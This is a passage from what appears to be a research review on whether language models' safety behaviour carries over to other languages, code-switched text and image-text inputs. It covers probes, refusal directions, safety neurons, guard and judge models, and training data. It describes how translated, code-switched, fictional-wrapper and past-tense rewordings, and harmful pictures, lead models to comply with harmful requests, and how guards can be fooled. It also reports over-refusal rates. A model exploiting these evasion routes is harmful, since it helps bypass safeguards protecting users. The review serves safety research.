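For the internal measurements, Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language, and computed a refusal direction from English. They describe two failures:

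- In "semantic recovery failure", the activations barely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Yoruba and Zulu, probes fell to near chance in the later layers.
- In "subthreshold activation", the activations distinguish them, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to trigger a refusal. In Tier 3, probes generally kept an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where models often complied.

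Another measurement fits the invented example of the threshold. Ifebi and colleagues fitted a direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in all the languages, then measured the gap between the two groups along it:

| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

In Tier 4, the gap was close to zero on all three models. The shared direction therefore exists, but harmful prompts in other languages lie less far along it.

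The two failures are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. When Ifebi and colleagues classified each language layer by layer, they found mostly a mixture, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. They found a few cases of a missing harm signal alone, all in Tier 4, and none in which a strong harm signal failed to produce a refusal signal. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal on Aya and Llama (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68) but with a stronger one on Qwen (+0.53).

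The directions that the probes use also differed between languages. The angle to the English directions was 40–65° for the other Tier 1 languages and close to 90° for Tier 4, where an English probe would be almost useless. Part of this angle may be noise, because each probe has thousands of weights and was trained on only 385 pairs. Training two English probes on separate halves of the data would show how large an angle arises by chance.

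#### What the geometry implies for code-switching

Ifebi and colleagues propose that code-switching disrupts how a model identifies the language of its input. The main geometric results support this only indirectly, because they use fully translated prompts. The data are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model detects harm mainly from the harmful words and translating them weakens that signal.

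They acknowledge that their causal account rests on correlations, and leave direct tests to future work. One such test is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher could copy the activations of the harmful words from the English version of a prompt into the run on the code-switched version. If the model then refused, the weak signal from those words would be the likely cause of its original compliance. If it still complied, the problem would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the model handles the change of language.

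### Single-modality shortcuts in image tests

A probe that seems to detect when a picture and a question are dangerous together may have learned only to recognise dangerous-looking pictures. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five public image–text safety benchmarks in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* and found that each contained a shortcut based on the image or the text alone.

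In three of the five datasets, simple colour statistics predicted the labels, with an AUROC of 0.89 for part of MOSSBench, 0.99 for VLGuard and 1.00 for MMSafeAware. In the other two, VSCBench and MSSBench, colour statistics did close to chance, but a probe that used only the model's image activations reached 0.88 to 0.90 on new pictures. The picture comes before the question in these models' input, and each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the activations the probe used could not depend on the question.

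MSSBench pairs one request with a safe and an unsafe picture, such as a clear path and the edge of a cliff. Each picture keeps the same label whatever the request, so a probe can score well on the test using the picture alone. This flaw doesn't excuse the models that failed to warn users in the test.

Pairing each picture with both a harmless and a harmful question removes this shortcut, but a probe can then predict the label from the question's wording alone. On 198 such pictures, a probe given the questions with a plain grey image scored 0.96.

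#### A control that neither modality can solve alone

To block both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four cases from MSSBench. With a picture of fresh or spoiled food, a group would look like this:

| Picture | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

A probe succeeds on a group if it gives the unsafe case the highest score. A probe that uses only the picture gives both spoiled-food cases the same score, so it can only guess between them and can't exceed 50%. The same limit applies to a probe that uses only the question, because it gives both requests to serve the food the same score.

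Zhang and colleagues trained a joint probe on activations that depend on both the picture and the question. For comparison, they ran the model on each part separately, placed the two lists of activations side by side and trained a probe on the result. They did this at four depths, two of which are shown here:

| Model | Joint, intermediate layer | Separate, intermediate layer | Joint, late layer | Separate, late layer |
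|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 95.8% | 93.0% | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 93.0% | 85.9% | 55.6% | 80.3% |

The joint results show that the activations contain information about both the scene and the request, but not that the model has combined them. On Qwen3-VL, a probe on separately encoded parts does almost as well. Such a probe can only add a score for the picture to a score for the question, like the additive model in the theory section, and that is enough to rank the one case where both are suspicious first. A stricter control would use a pattern that addition can't capture, such as pairs of pictures and prescriptions that are safe only when the two match.

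Probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues trained on VSCBench and tested on MSSBench, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the transferred probes caught on average 6–14% of the unsafe cases, while probes trained on the target benchmark caught 34–89%. Adjusting the threshold couldn't fix this, because the probes no longer reliably ranked unsafe cases above safe ones. These tests used the image-only probe, so they show that the shortcuts are specific to each benchmark but give little evidence about how well the joint probe would transfer.

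#### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe is an extra classifier that the researcher trains, so it can find a pattern that the model's later layers ignore. On SmolVLM2, the joint probe's accuracy fell from 93.0% at the intermediate layer to 55.6% just before the model began its answer. By then, a simple probe could no longer read most of the information about the combination that was available earlier. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers, so their results can't show whether the models used the information.

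The content of unsafe answers gives some indication of whether the model missed the harm. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL 8B to image–text pairs with harmless wording. They use "cross-modal safety drift" for the loss of safety when a picture makes harmless wording harmful. In 37% of the answers, the model seemed to overlook the risky content. In the other 63%, it responded to that content without recognising the danger, for example by identifying an object as a firearm and then explaining how to swap its parts. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often answer a factual question about a hazard correctly but still judge the situation safe.

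Attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on others, suggest that failure to notice the harm in a picture is also part of the problem. In the layers most closely linked to refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while risky parts of a picture received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually takes up many more positions than a short question, so each part of it tends to receive a smaller share.

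In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) kept the question the same and changed only the object in the picture. The activations of LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, barely separated dangerous objects from safe ones. Adding a short description of the picture to the prompt increased the separation and the model's attention to the object. The description and picture together worked better than the description alone.

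### Switching neurons off

Intervening on single neurons can test whether a model uses the same parts for text and images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They used probes only to choose candidate neurons, then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests. They kept a neuron if this reduced the model's tendency to refuse far more than the same change to control neurons did. They repeated the search up to three times because other neurons can take over when some are switched off.

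They found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, but at most nine visual ones and none in two models. Switching them off changed refusal rates as follows:

| Input | Text neurons off | Visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Directly harmful question, with or without a picture | −43 points on average | About 1 point on average |
| Neutral question with a harmful picture | −20 points on average | From −7 to +24 points |

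The second row matters most for carry-over because the question is neutral, so the harm comes from the picture, yet neurons found using text alone still account for many of the refusals. Safety training in text evidently affects how these models respond to harmful pictures.

Li and colleagues' control experiment weakens their further conclusion that visual safety is spread over at least 50 directions while text safety needs about five. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing one visual direction lowered refusals by 30 points, compared with 5 points for one random direction. Removing fifty visual directions lowered refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 for fifty random ones. Subtracting the effect of random removal leaves 25 points for one direction and 28 for fifty, so a single direction accounts for most of the effect.

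In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", but a judge model still counted many of the answers as refusals.

#### Neurons shared across languages and modalities

*One Anchor for All* seems to reach a different conclusion about images. In it, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly both to harmful pictures with safe text and to harmful text with safe pictures. They dropped those that also respond strongly to harmless inputs, and kept those that met these conditions in English and at least one other language. They then switched off different sets of neurons in Qwen3-VL 8B. The unsafe-response rates, averaged over ten languages, were:

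| Neurons switched off | Risk mainly in the picture | Risk mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Shared across modalities only | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| Shared across modalities and languages | 50.4% | 51.0% |

Turning off the fully shared neurons changed accuracy on two tests of general ability by less than one percentage point, so the damage was largely specific to safety.

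The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect on its own, whereas Shi and colleagues chose neurons by their activity and tested them as a group. A large set of neurons with small individual effects would pass Shi's test but fail Li's. Both studies found neurons that affect refusal of both harmful text and harmful pictures.

Shi and colleagues next trained only the fully shared neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, on pictures with English text. They tested the models on pictures with text in ten languages, so most of the combinations were not in this training. Where the risk was mainly in the picture, the unsafe-response rate fell from 30.1% to 4.9% on Gemma 3 4B, from 23.6% to 5.7% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 30.7% to 10.0% on Qwen3-VL. Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian were not used to choose the neurons, but the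 average rate for these four languages also fell on all three models. On Qwen3-VL, it fell from 35.2% to 13.0%. However, the Norwegian rate on Llama rose from 9.5% to 11.1%.

The choice of neurons explains only part of this success. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons achieved 49–63% of the reduction, depending on the model and the type of risk, so much of the carry-over must come from the English image–text data. Some of the gain on Gemma may also come from greater caution, since it refused 20 of 218 harmless requests after training, up from four. Qwen3-VL refused 14, down from 15.

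### Carrying a text-learned signal over to images

If harmful pictures and harmful text affect refusal through the same parts of a model, a refusal direction computed from text should also work on images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this on three models by strengthening each picture's signal along the text direction. At most layers, this increased refusals more for unsafe pictures than for safe ones. But it also caused many needless refusals, and at one layer Gemma 3 4B refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

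The cause was a component that appears in the activations whenever there is a picture and happens to point towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated it by averaging activations over randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, and subtracted it:

h_centred = h − mean(h on coloured images)

After this correction, unsafe pictures fell on the refusal side and safe ones on the acceptance side. The text direction had carried over, but the raw projection had hidden this. The same problem could affect comparisons between languages. Ifebi and colleagues compared raw projections in every language with a fixed threshold, so a constant shift caused by the language itself could look like a weak harm signal.

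Simply adding a picture can also reduce refusals. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) added pictures to prompts that LLaVA-1.5 7B refused as text. The model then opened with a standard refusal phrase only 15.9% of the time. Subtracting the average shift that harmless pictures cause in the model's activations raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%. Across five models, with three layers tested in each, subtracting the image shift restored more refusals than subtracting a random direction in 13 of 15 cases.

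The measured effect depends heavily on how researchers count refusals. When a judge model scored the answers, the average gain in the 15 cases fell from 41 points to 8. The judge counted 81–95% of the unaltered answers as refusals or deflections, so the pictures had suppressed the standard refusal phrases much more than the refusals. Yin and colleagues also found that the image shift overlaps only partly with a refusal direction computed from text. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35, where 1 means identical directions.

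Xiao and colleagues applied the idea to harm that arises from combining an image with text. They took a model's average activation on harmful text it had refused and subtracted its average activation on risky image–text pairs it had answered. Adding the resulting direction at certain layers increased refusals much more for risky pairs than for harmless ones. They then refined the direction on 300 risky pairs and 217 harmless questions, without changing the model's parameters.

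On SIUO, where the parts of each pair are safe separately but unsafe together, unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% for Qwen3-VL and from 33.7% to 61.0% for Gemma 3, so the models weren't simply refusing more. Qwen3-VL improved more on VLSBench, from 34.1% to 1.5% unsafe answers, but this is weaker evidence because the 300 risky pairs came from that benchmark.

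This is the best evidence so far that a model's response to harmful text can help with harm that exists only in a combination of image and text. It comes from an intervention that works even when the wording of the input doesn't reveal the harm. But Xiao and colleagues used risky image–text pairs both to compute the direction and to refine it, so it wasn't learned from text alone. Adding the direction also increased attention to the risky parts of the pictures, so it may have helped the models notice hazards as well as act on them. SIUO doesn't match each dangerous pair with a similar safe one, so the results can't show how often the altered models would give needless warnings about similar but safe situations.

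## Guard models, reward models and automated judges on mixed inputs

Errors in guard models let harm through in products. They also affect the labels that guard and judge models supply for safety training and for research on it. Errors in a reward model affect what the main model learns. If the same classifier screens a product and measures its safety, any harm it misses on mixed inputs won't show up in the measurements.

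In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) labeled data for a 17-language guard model of the same name by running Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o on English examples. They settled disagreements using existing labels and a third model, then copied the resulting labels to translations of each example. Three people checked each of 50 examples per language. They agreed only moderately on what was harmful, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority labels for an English text and its translation nearly always matched, so the translations mostly kept the meaning. However, any error in an English label also spread to the other 16 languages.

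A guard can also add less protection when it shares training sources with the main model. Suppose the main model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10% of harmful answers. If the errors are independent, a harmful answer gets past the guard for 0.5% of the requests. If the guard misses exactly the cases that the main model gets wrong, the figure stays at 5%. Mixed inputs could cause such shared errors, because both systems usually learn safety mostly from English prose.

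### Guards on two or more languages

Kumar and colleagues tested guards on the code-switched requests that Yoo and colleagues had built from up to ten languages. They also tested the collection those requests came from, in English and in other languages one at a time. The F1 scores were:

| Guard | English | Other languages, one at a time | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Ministral version) | 95.2 | 83.1 | 90.0 |
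| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Google moderation | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.8 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| Perspective API | 53.8 | 45.4 | 32.5 |

Code-switching lowered most scores compared with English, though Llama Guard 3 barely changed and Google's service lost only one point. But every guard except Perspective API scored higher on code-switched text than on single languages other than English. On a second collection, the Qwen version of PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 on translated text and 85.1 on code-switched text. In that collection, only Google's service scored lower on code-switched text than on translated text, by less than a point. As with the main models, leaving English seems to cause most of the loss, and mixing adds little. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling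 Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) found much the same for four older guards.

Ten languages in one prompt is unusual. In tests of their own guard, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, mixed English with one other language at a time. The single-language average in this table includes English:

| Guard | Safety data | English | Single-language average | English mixed with another |
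|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 | 30,000 English examples | 86.7 | 36.0 | 45.6 |
| WildGuard | 86,800 English examples | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English examples, with reasoning | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| MrGuard | 30,000 English and 6,000 other examples, with reasoning | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 |

The test contains only unsafe prompts, so a guard can't raise a false alarm, and F1 depends only on the share r that it catches:

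F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

Aegis-2.0 caught about 77% of the unsafe prompts in English but only about 30% of the mixed ones. MrGuard caught about 96% of the English prompts and about 94% of the mixed ones.

MrGuard and Aegis-2.0 share a base model and English data, so the gap between them must come from what MrGuard adds: translated examples, localised variants of them, and training to write out its reasoning. Reasoning seems to matter a great deal, because GuardReasoner loses only 2.4 points on mixed prompts although its safety data is entirely English. Explaining a bilingual prompt before classifying it may help in the same way as restating it in one language.

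Some guards may do well on such a test only because they flag too many non-English prompts. In the 2024 tests, an earlier Aegis guard scored higher in other languages than in English on a collection containing only unsafe prompts. The same guard often flagged harmless prompts in languages with little training data, so it probably scored higher because it was worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

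#### Harmless text around a harmful request

Surrounding text can affect a guard more than switching languages within a sentence. When Yang, Dan and colleagues placed harmful requests among unrelated harmless questions in another language, Llama Guard 3's average F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7 and MrGuard's from 96.5 to 92.4. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports a milder effect from retrieved documents. Harmless Wikipedia articles made guards more likely to choose the label "safe", which reduced false alarms on safe queries but also made them miss unsafe ones. A guard that averages over the whole input would behave this way, but a safe decision needs to depend on the worst part and on how the parts combine.

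#### Training on one written form

*BanglaShield* (2026) tests carry-over in a more controlled way. It trained copies of a guard model on Bangla script, code-mixed Bangla or romanised Bangla, and tested each copy on all three. The copies trained on Bangla script and on code-mixed text had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for each class) between 76.3 and 87.2 on both of those forms, but only 39.4 and 42.9 on romanised Bangla. The copy trained on romanised Bangla scored 80.2 on that form but 34.6 on code-mixed text.

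Training on one pure form carried over to a mixture but not to a different pure form. The guard's performance evidently depended more on how closely the text resembled its training data than on whether the text was mixed. A copy of the guard trained on all three forms scored at least 84.4 on each.

### A threshold that depends on the language

A guard or reward model often produces a score, and the developer chooses a threshold for accepting an answer. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward and judge models on the same content in 23 languages. The models tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data. One reward model scored a poor answer about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a single threshold rejected the English version and accepted the Ukrainian.

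The usual check does not reveal this problem because it only measures whether the reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. If every Ukrainian score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But a model trained on these scores with reinforcement learning might learn to earn extra reward by switching languages.

Setting a threshold for each language seems an obvious remedy. For the four reward models, it reduced the average gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues then showed how it fails on mixed text, using safety examples with Hindi content in an English frame:

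1. In pure English, half of the scores were above −22.06, so that became the English threshold.
2. In pure Hindi, half were above −13.45, so the Hindi threshold was 8.6 points higher.
3. A standard language-identification program labelled 44% of the mixed examples as English.
4. The system therefore compared their scores with the English threshold, and accepted 75% of them instead of the intended 50%.

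For instance, an example that scores −18 fails the Hindi threshold but passes the English one. If the system accepted 50% of the correctly identified examples, its overall acceptance rate would be 0.44 × 75% + 0.56 × 50% = 61%. Some test prompts are borderline and harmless, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

Better language identification would help only partly, because the Hindi threshold was set on pure Hindi and may not accept half of the mixed examples. The underlying problem is that a system that routes inputs by kind has to choose one kind for an input that has two. The system could instead apply the strictest threshold for any language present, but a threshold of −13.45 would reject more than half of the pure English answers if the program mistakenly detected some Hindi in them. Setting a threshold directly on mixed examples would be more reliable.

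Routing by modality can fail in a worse way, because no guard sees the whole input. If a product sends a photograph of cleaning fluid to an image guard and the question about the toddler to a text guard, each guard can correctly pass its part while the product misses the danger of the two together. Sending an input to the wrong guard is also risky. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which was designed for conversations about images, labelled every image as safe in three tests that used images alone.

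### Training on some modalities and testing on others

A single guard for all modalities avoids the need for routing. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built one for text, images, video and audio. To test transfer, they trained versions on three of these modalities and tested each on the fourth. Leaving out text, images or video lowered the F1 score on the omitted modality by only 1.5 to 3.4 points, and leaving out audio did not lower it.

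For images, the guard's F1 was 78.3 with image training and 76.8 without it. The base model scored 56.3 on the same kind of test, so training on the other modalities alone produced about 93% of the gain (20.5 of 22 points). One of the two audio tests is a text collection read aloud, and versions trained without text did worse on it. Written examples therefore seem to help the guard recognise the same content in speech.

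These are transfers to pure inputs, but another experiment in the study is close to the composition experiment missing from research on the main models. The full training set included each of the four modalities on its own and pairs of images with text, but no pairs of video or audio with text. Zhu and colleagues trained one version only on labels and another on labels with written explanations. Both versions did better than the base model on each modality alone. On video–text and audio–text pairs, the label-only version became less accurate than the base model, while the version trained with explanations became more accurate.

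Better performance on the parts therefore did not guarantee better performance on new combinations. Both versions learned from the same inputs, so the difference came from the training method. The study reports only accuracy for these pairs, as it does for tests without safe examples, so part of the improvement could come from flagging more inputs.

### How far a guard can measure a change in safety

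In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested whether a guard's errors cancel out when researchers compare a model before and after training, as is sometimes assumed. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, and used Qwen3Guard to label the model's answers to harmful requests. The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs. They detected no change in English.

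Three native speakers from outside the team and one of the researchers then read Korean answers from one of these runs without knowing which model had written them. The guard had measured a rise of 14.1 points on that run. The outside readers found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while the researcher, who read some of the answers, detected no rise. The damage to safety was probably real, but the guard overstated it.

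The guard's errors didn't cancel because fine-tuning changed how the model wrote as well as how safe it was. In one set of answers that the researcher had marked safe, the guard wrongly flagged 3 of 148 from the original model (2%) and 9 of 135 from the fine-tuned one (7%). On Korean answers to harmless prompts, its flag rate was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model. If that whole increase came from false alarms, and false alarms rose by as much on harmful requests, the measured rise of 12.7 points would shrink to 7.2. But nobody read the answers to the harmless prompts, so some of those flags may be correct.

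The guard matched human labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, while three other judges, including a version of PolyGuard, matched them on 18 to 22, so replacing the guard would not have been an easy solution. With only 30 answers, the difference between 22 and 24 could easily be chance.

#### The cost of adding refusals

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the damage. One added 47 of the original model's own refusals to the fine-tuning data, either once or in five copies. The other, SafeGrad, used the same refusals to adjust each training step so that it conflicted less with safety. Averaged over the two runs that the comparison uses, the guard's figures were:

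| Training | Korean answers flagged | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Harmless instructions only | 17.2% | 6.0% |
| With SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| With 47 refusals added once | 8.4% | 14.8% |
| With five copies of the 47 refusals | 6.2% | 15.0% |

Adding the refusals raised English over-refusal by about five points compared with either SafeGrad or the original model, and by about nine points compared with fine-tuning on harmless instructions alone. The five copies gave the lowest rate of flagged Korean answers, but part of this advantage may come from how the guard responds to explicit refusal phrases, which the added data teaches. Every test in the study uses one language at a time, so the guard's errors could be larger or smaller on mixed inputs.

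### Errors that favour either conclusion

The effect of such errors on a study is easy to calculate. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s·u + f·(1 − u)

In this invented example, the judge works well on answers to pure inputs but may fail in two different ways on answers to mixed ones:

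| Input | Truly unsafe | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Mixed, with a judge that misses harm | 20% | 45% | 2% | 10.6% |
| Mixed, with a judge that flags too much | 10% | 90% | 12% | 19.8% |

In the second row, the study would report that safety training carried over perfectly, even though the main model gives unsafe responses twice as often on mixed inputs. In the third row, it would report that the unsafe-response rate had almost doubled when the rate hadn't changed.

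In research on mixed inputs, an automated judge could plausibly undercount or overcount harm. A judge that reads only the reply will miss harm that comes from the combination of inputs, such as when the reply offers encouraging words and the user's photograph shows a rooftop. A judge that treats unfamiliar mixtures of languages as suspicious will count some harmless replies as harmful. When a newer main model understands its inputs better, the style and language of its answers can also change, which can change the judge's error rate.

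If researchers measure s and f for each kind of input, they can correct the result:

u = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the second row, this gives (10.6 − 2) / (45 − 2) = 20%, the true rate. The correction needs human labels for each kind, and few studies have enough. Even the study that translated request wording and harmful content separately had humans audit only about 20 answers for each of its nine configurations, 185 in total. With 100 unsafe answers of one kind, an estimate of 80% for s would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If 10% of the answers are unsafe, people would have to read about 1,000 to find those 100.

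## Training data: which combinations to include, and at what cost

To make a model safer on mixed inputs, a developer can add more kinds of unmixed input to the safety data, add some combinations of those kinds, add matched pairs in which one change reverses the correct response, or train the model to respond the same way to different forms of the same request. Each option teaches the model something different, and most can make it refuse more harmless requests.

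### More kinds of pure input

Translating harmful requests with a language model is difficult, because a well-trained model often refuses to do it. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by building their dataset, MSafeTemp, from templates. With a harmless request as the example, the method works like this:

1. A model replaces the words that determine whether a request is harmful with a labelled slot. "Explain how to grow tomatoes at home" becomes "Explain how to grow [plant] at home".
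2. The model translates the template. The empty slot leaves nothing harmful to refuse.
3. The model fills the slot in the new language, sometimes with harmful words, sometimes with harmless ones and sometimes with names from the local culture.
4. A second model checks the wording and whether the finished request is harmful or harmless as intended.

The researchers expanded 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Harmful and harmless prompts from the same template have nearly the same wording, so sentence form gives a model little help in deciding whether to refuse. The researchers also added about 25,000 short harmless tasks to the training data, because almost all the short requests in the safety data were otherwise answered with refusals.

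They fine-tuned several models on this data together with general instructions, then applied DPO. On a separate test in 60 languages, the results before and after both steps were:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
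| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Over-refusal was higher after fine-tuning alone, at 13.4%, 28.4% and 14.1%. DPO then reduced it, probably because most of the preference pairs taught the models to answer. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts. The measured rates may overstate the remaining over-refusal, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

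The loss in maths may have little to do with safety. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instructions caused it, and some of their other runs support this. They fine-tuned five base models, which had only been pretrained, on the safety data without the general instructions. Maths accuracy fell by about five points in one model and by less than a point in another, but rose in the other three.

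#### Languages absent from the training data

Sixteen of the test languages did not appear in the training data. On translated requests in those languages, the unsafe-response rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. These final rates are at most 1.2 points above those for the languages in the training data. Some of the sixteen are closely related to a training language, as Galician is to Portuguese. But Llama's rate also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data.

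Amharic is a large exception that the averages don't show. Although it was in the training data, Olmo's unsafe-response rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the original model's comprehension of Amharic was too poor for it to give harmful answers, and training improved that comprehension more than it improved safety.

#### Wrapped requests

A wrapper is text around a request that changes how it is presented, such as a fictional setting. After training, unsafe answers to wrapped requests fell from 31.8% to 0.2% for Apertus, from 22.3% to 1.0% for Olmo and from 24.6% to 0.5% for Llama. Refusals of wrapped harmless requests rose by 3 points for Apertus, 11 for Olmo and 2 for Llama.

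These gains are large, but the training data contained about 56,000 wrapped harmful requests and 22,000 wrapped harmless ones. The result therefore shows that training on a combination works for that combination. A developer could measure carry-over by removing the wrapped examples, retraining and repeating the test.

### Adding some combinations

An experiment on writing skills suggests that a model doesn't need training examples of every combination. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a short text on a given topic that demonstrates several language skills at once, such as a metaphor and a logical inference. They fine-tuned two models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4, each demonstrating one, two or three skills.

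The experiment has the composition design that is missing from safety research. In the training texts that combined skills, all the skills were literary or rhetorical. The test used 48 other skills, in areas such as logic and common sense, which the models had seen only one at a time during fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model earned full marks:

| Skills in each training text | LLaMA-2 13B, 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | Mistral 7B, 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
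|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| One or two | 25 | 5 | 2 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| One, two or three | 37 | 9 | 2 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Training on single skills barely helped LLaMA-2 combine three or more of them. Training on pairs helped both models with larger combinations, and adding texts with three skills helped further on most of the tests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. That ability remained weak, and the best result with five skills was 13%.

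Including texts that combine more skills also made training more data-efficient. In a test on the full set of skills, LLaMA-2 scored full marks on 30% of three-skill tasks after training on 8,000 texts that included some with three skills, compared with 17% after training on about 10,000 texts with only one or two.

GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured its own style. When Claude 3 Opus graded LLaMA-2's texts, the scores were higher but showed the same pattern. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to safety. A refusal may be easier to combine with new forms than a metaphor is. However, the writing prompts list the skills to combine, whereas users don't say when a photograph makes a question dangerous.

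#### Mixed-language text without refusals

Developers can also add mixtures to general training to improve how a model represents them. In *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models first on text that mixes Korean and English within sentences, then on text that alternates between Korean and English sentences, and finally on text in each language separately. Each stage used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

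Qwen 2 7B's accuracy on a Korean knowledge test rose from 46.5% to 54.1%, while conventional training on separate Korean and English text raised it to 49.8%. English accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.0%, a slightly smaller drop than with conventional training.

Including mixed text mattered more than the order of the stages. A smaller version of Qwen 2 scored 29.0% on the Korean test after conventional training, 38.5% after training on all three kinds of text in random order, and 39.1% after training on them in the planned order. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding mixed text to existing training.

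The effect on safety was small. The researchers put harmful requests to the smaller model after each kind of training:

| Requests | Unsafe answers, conventional | Unsafe answers, curriculum | Understood, conventional | Understood, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3% | 27.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Korean | 34.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Korean and English mixed | 38.6% | 35.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

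The improvement for mixed requests amounts to about 11 answers out of 315, which could be chance. Still, the model understood more of the mixed requests without giving more harmful answers. The training contained no refusals aimed at mixed text, and adding some might produce a larger effect.

#### How few refusals can close a gap

In 2024, many models refused direct requests for harmful instructions but answered when the same requests were in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested how much data would fix this. They reworded 50 harmful behaviours into 394 past-tense requests and paired each with the same short refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on 50 other behaviours.

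The model is obsolete, but the experiment shows the cost of refusals clearly. The second column gives the share of behaviours for which at least one of 20 past-tense rewordings produced a harmful answer:

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Harmful answer in 20 attempts | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
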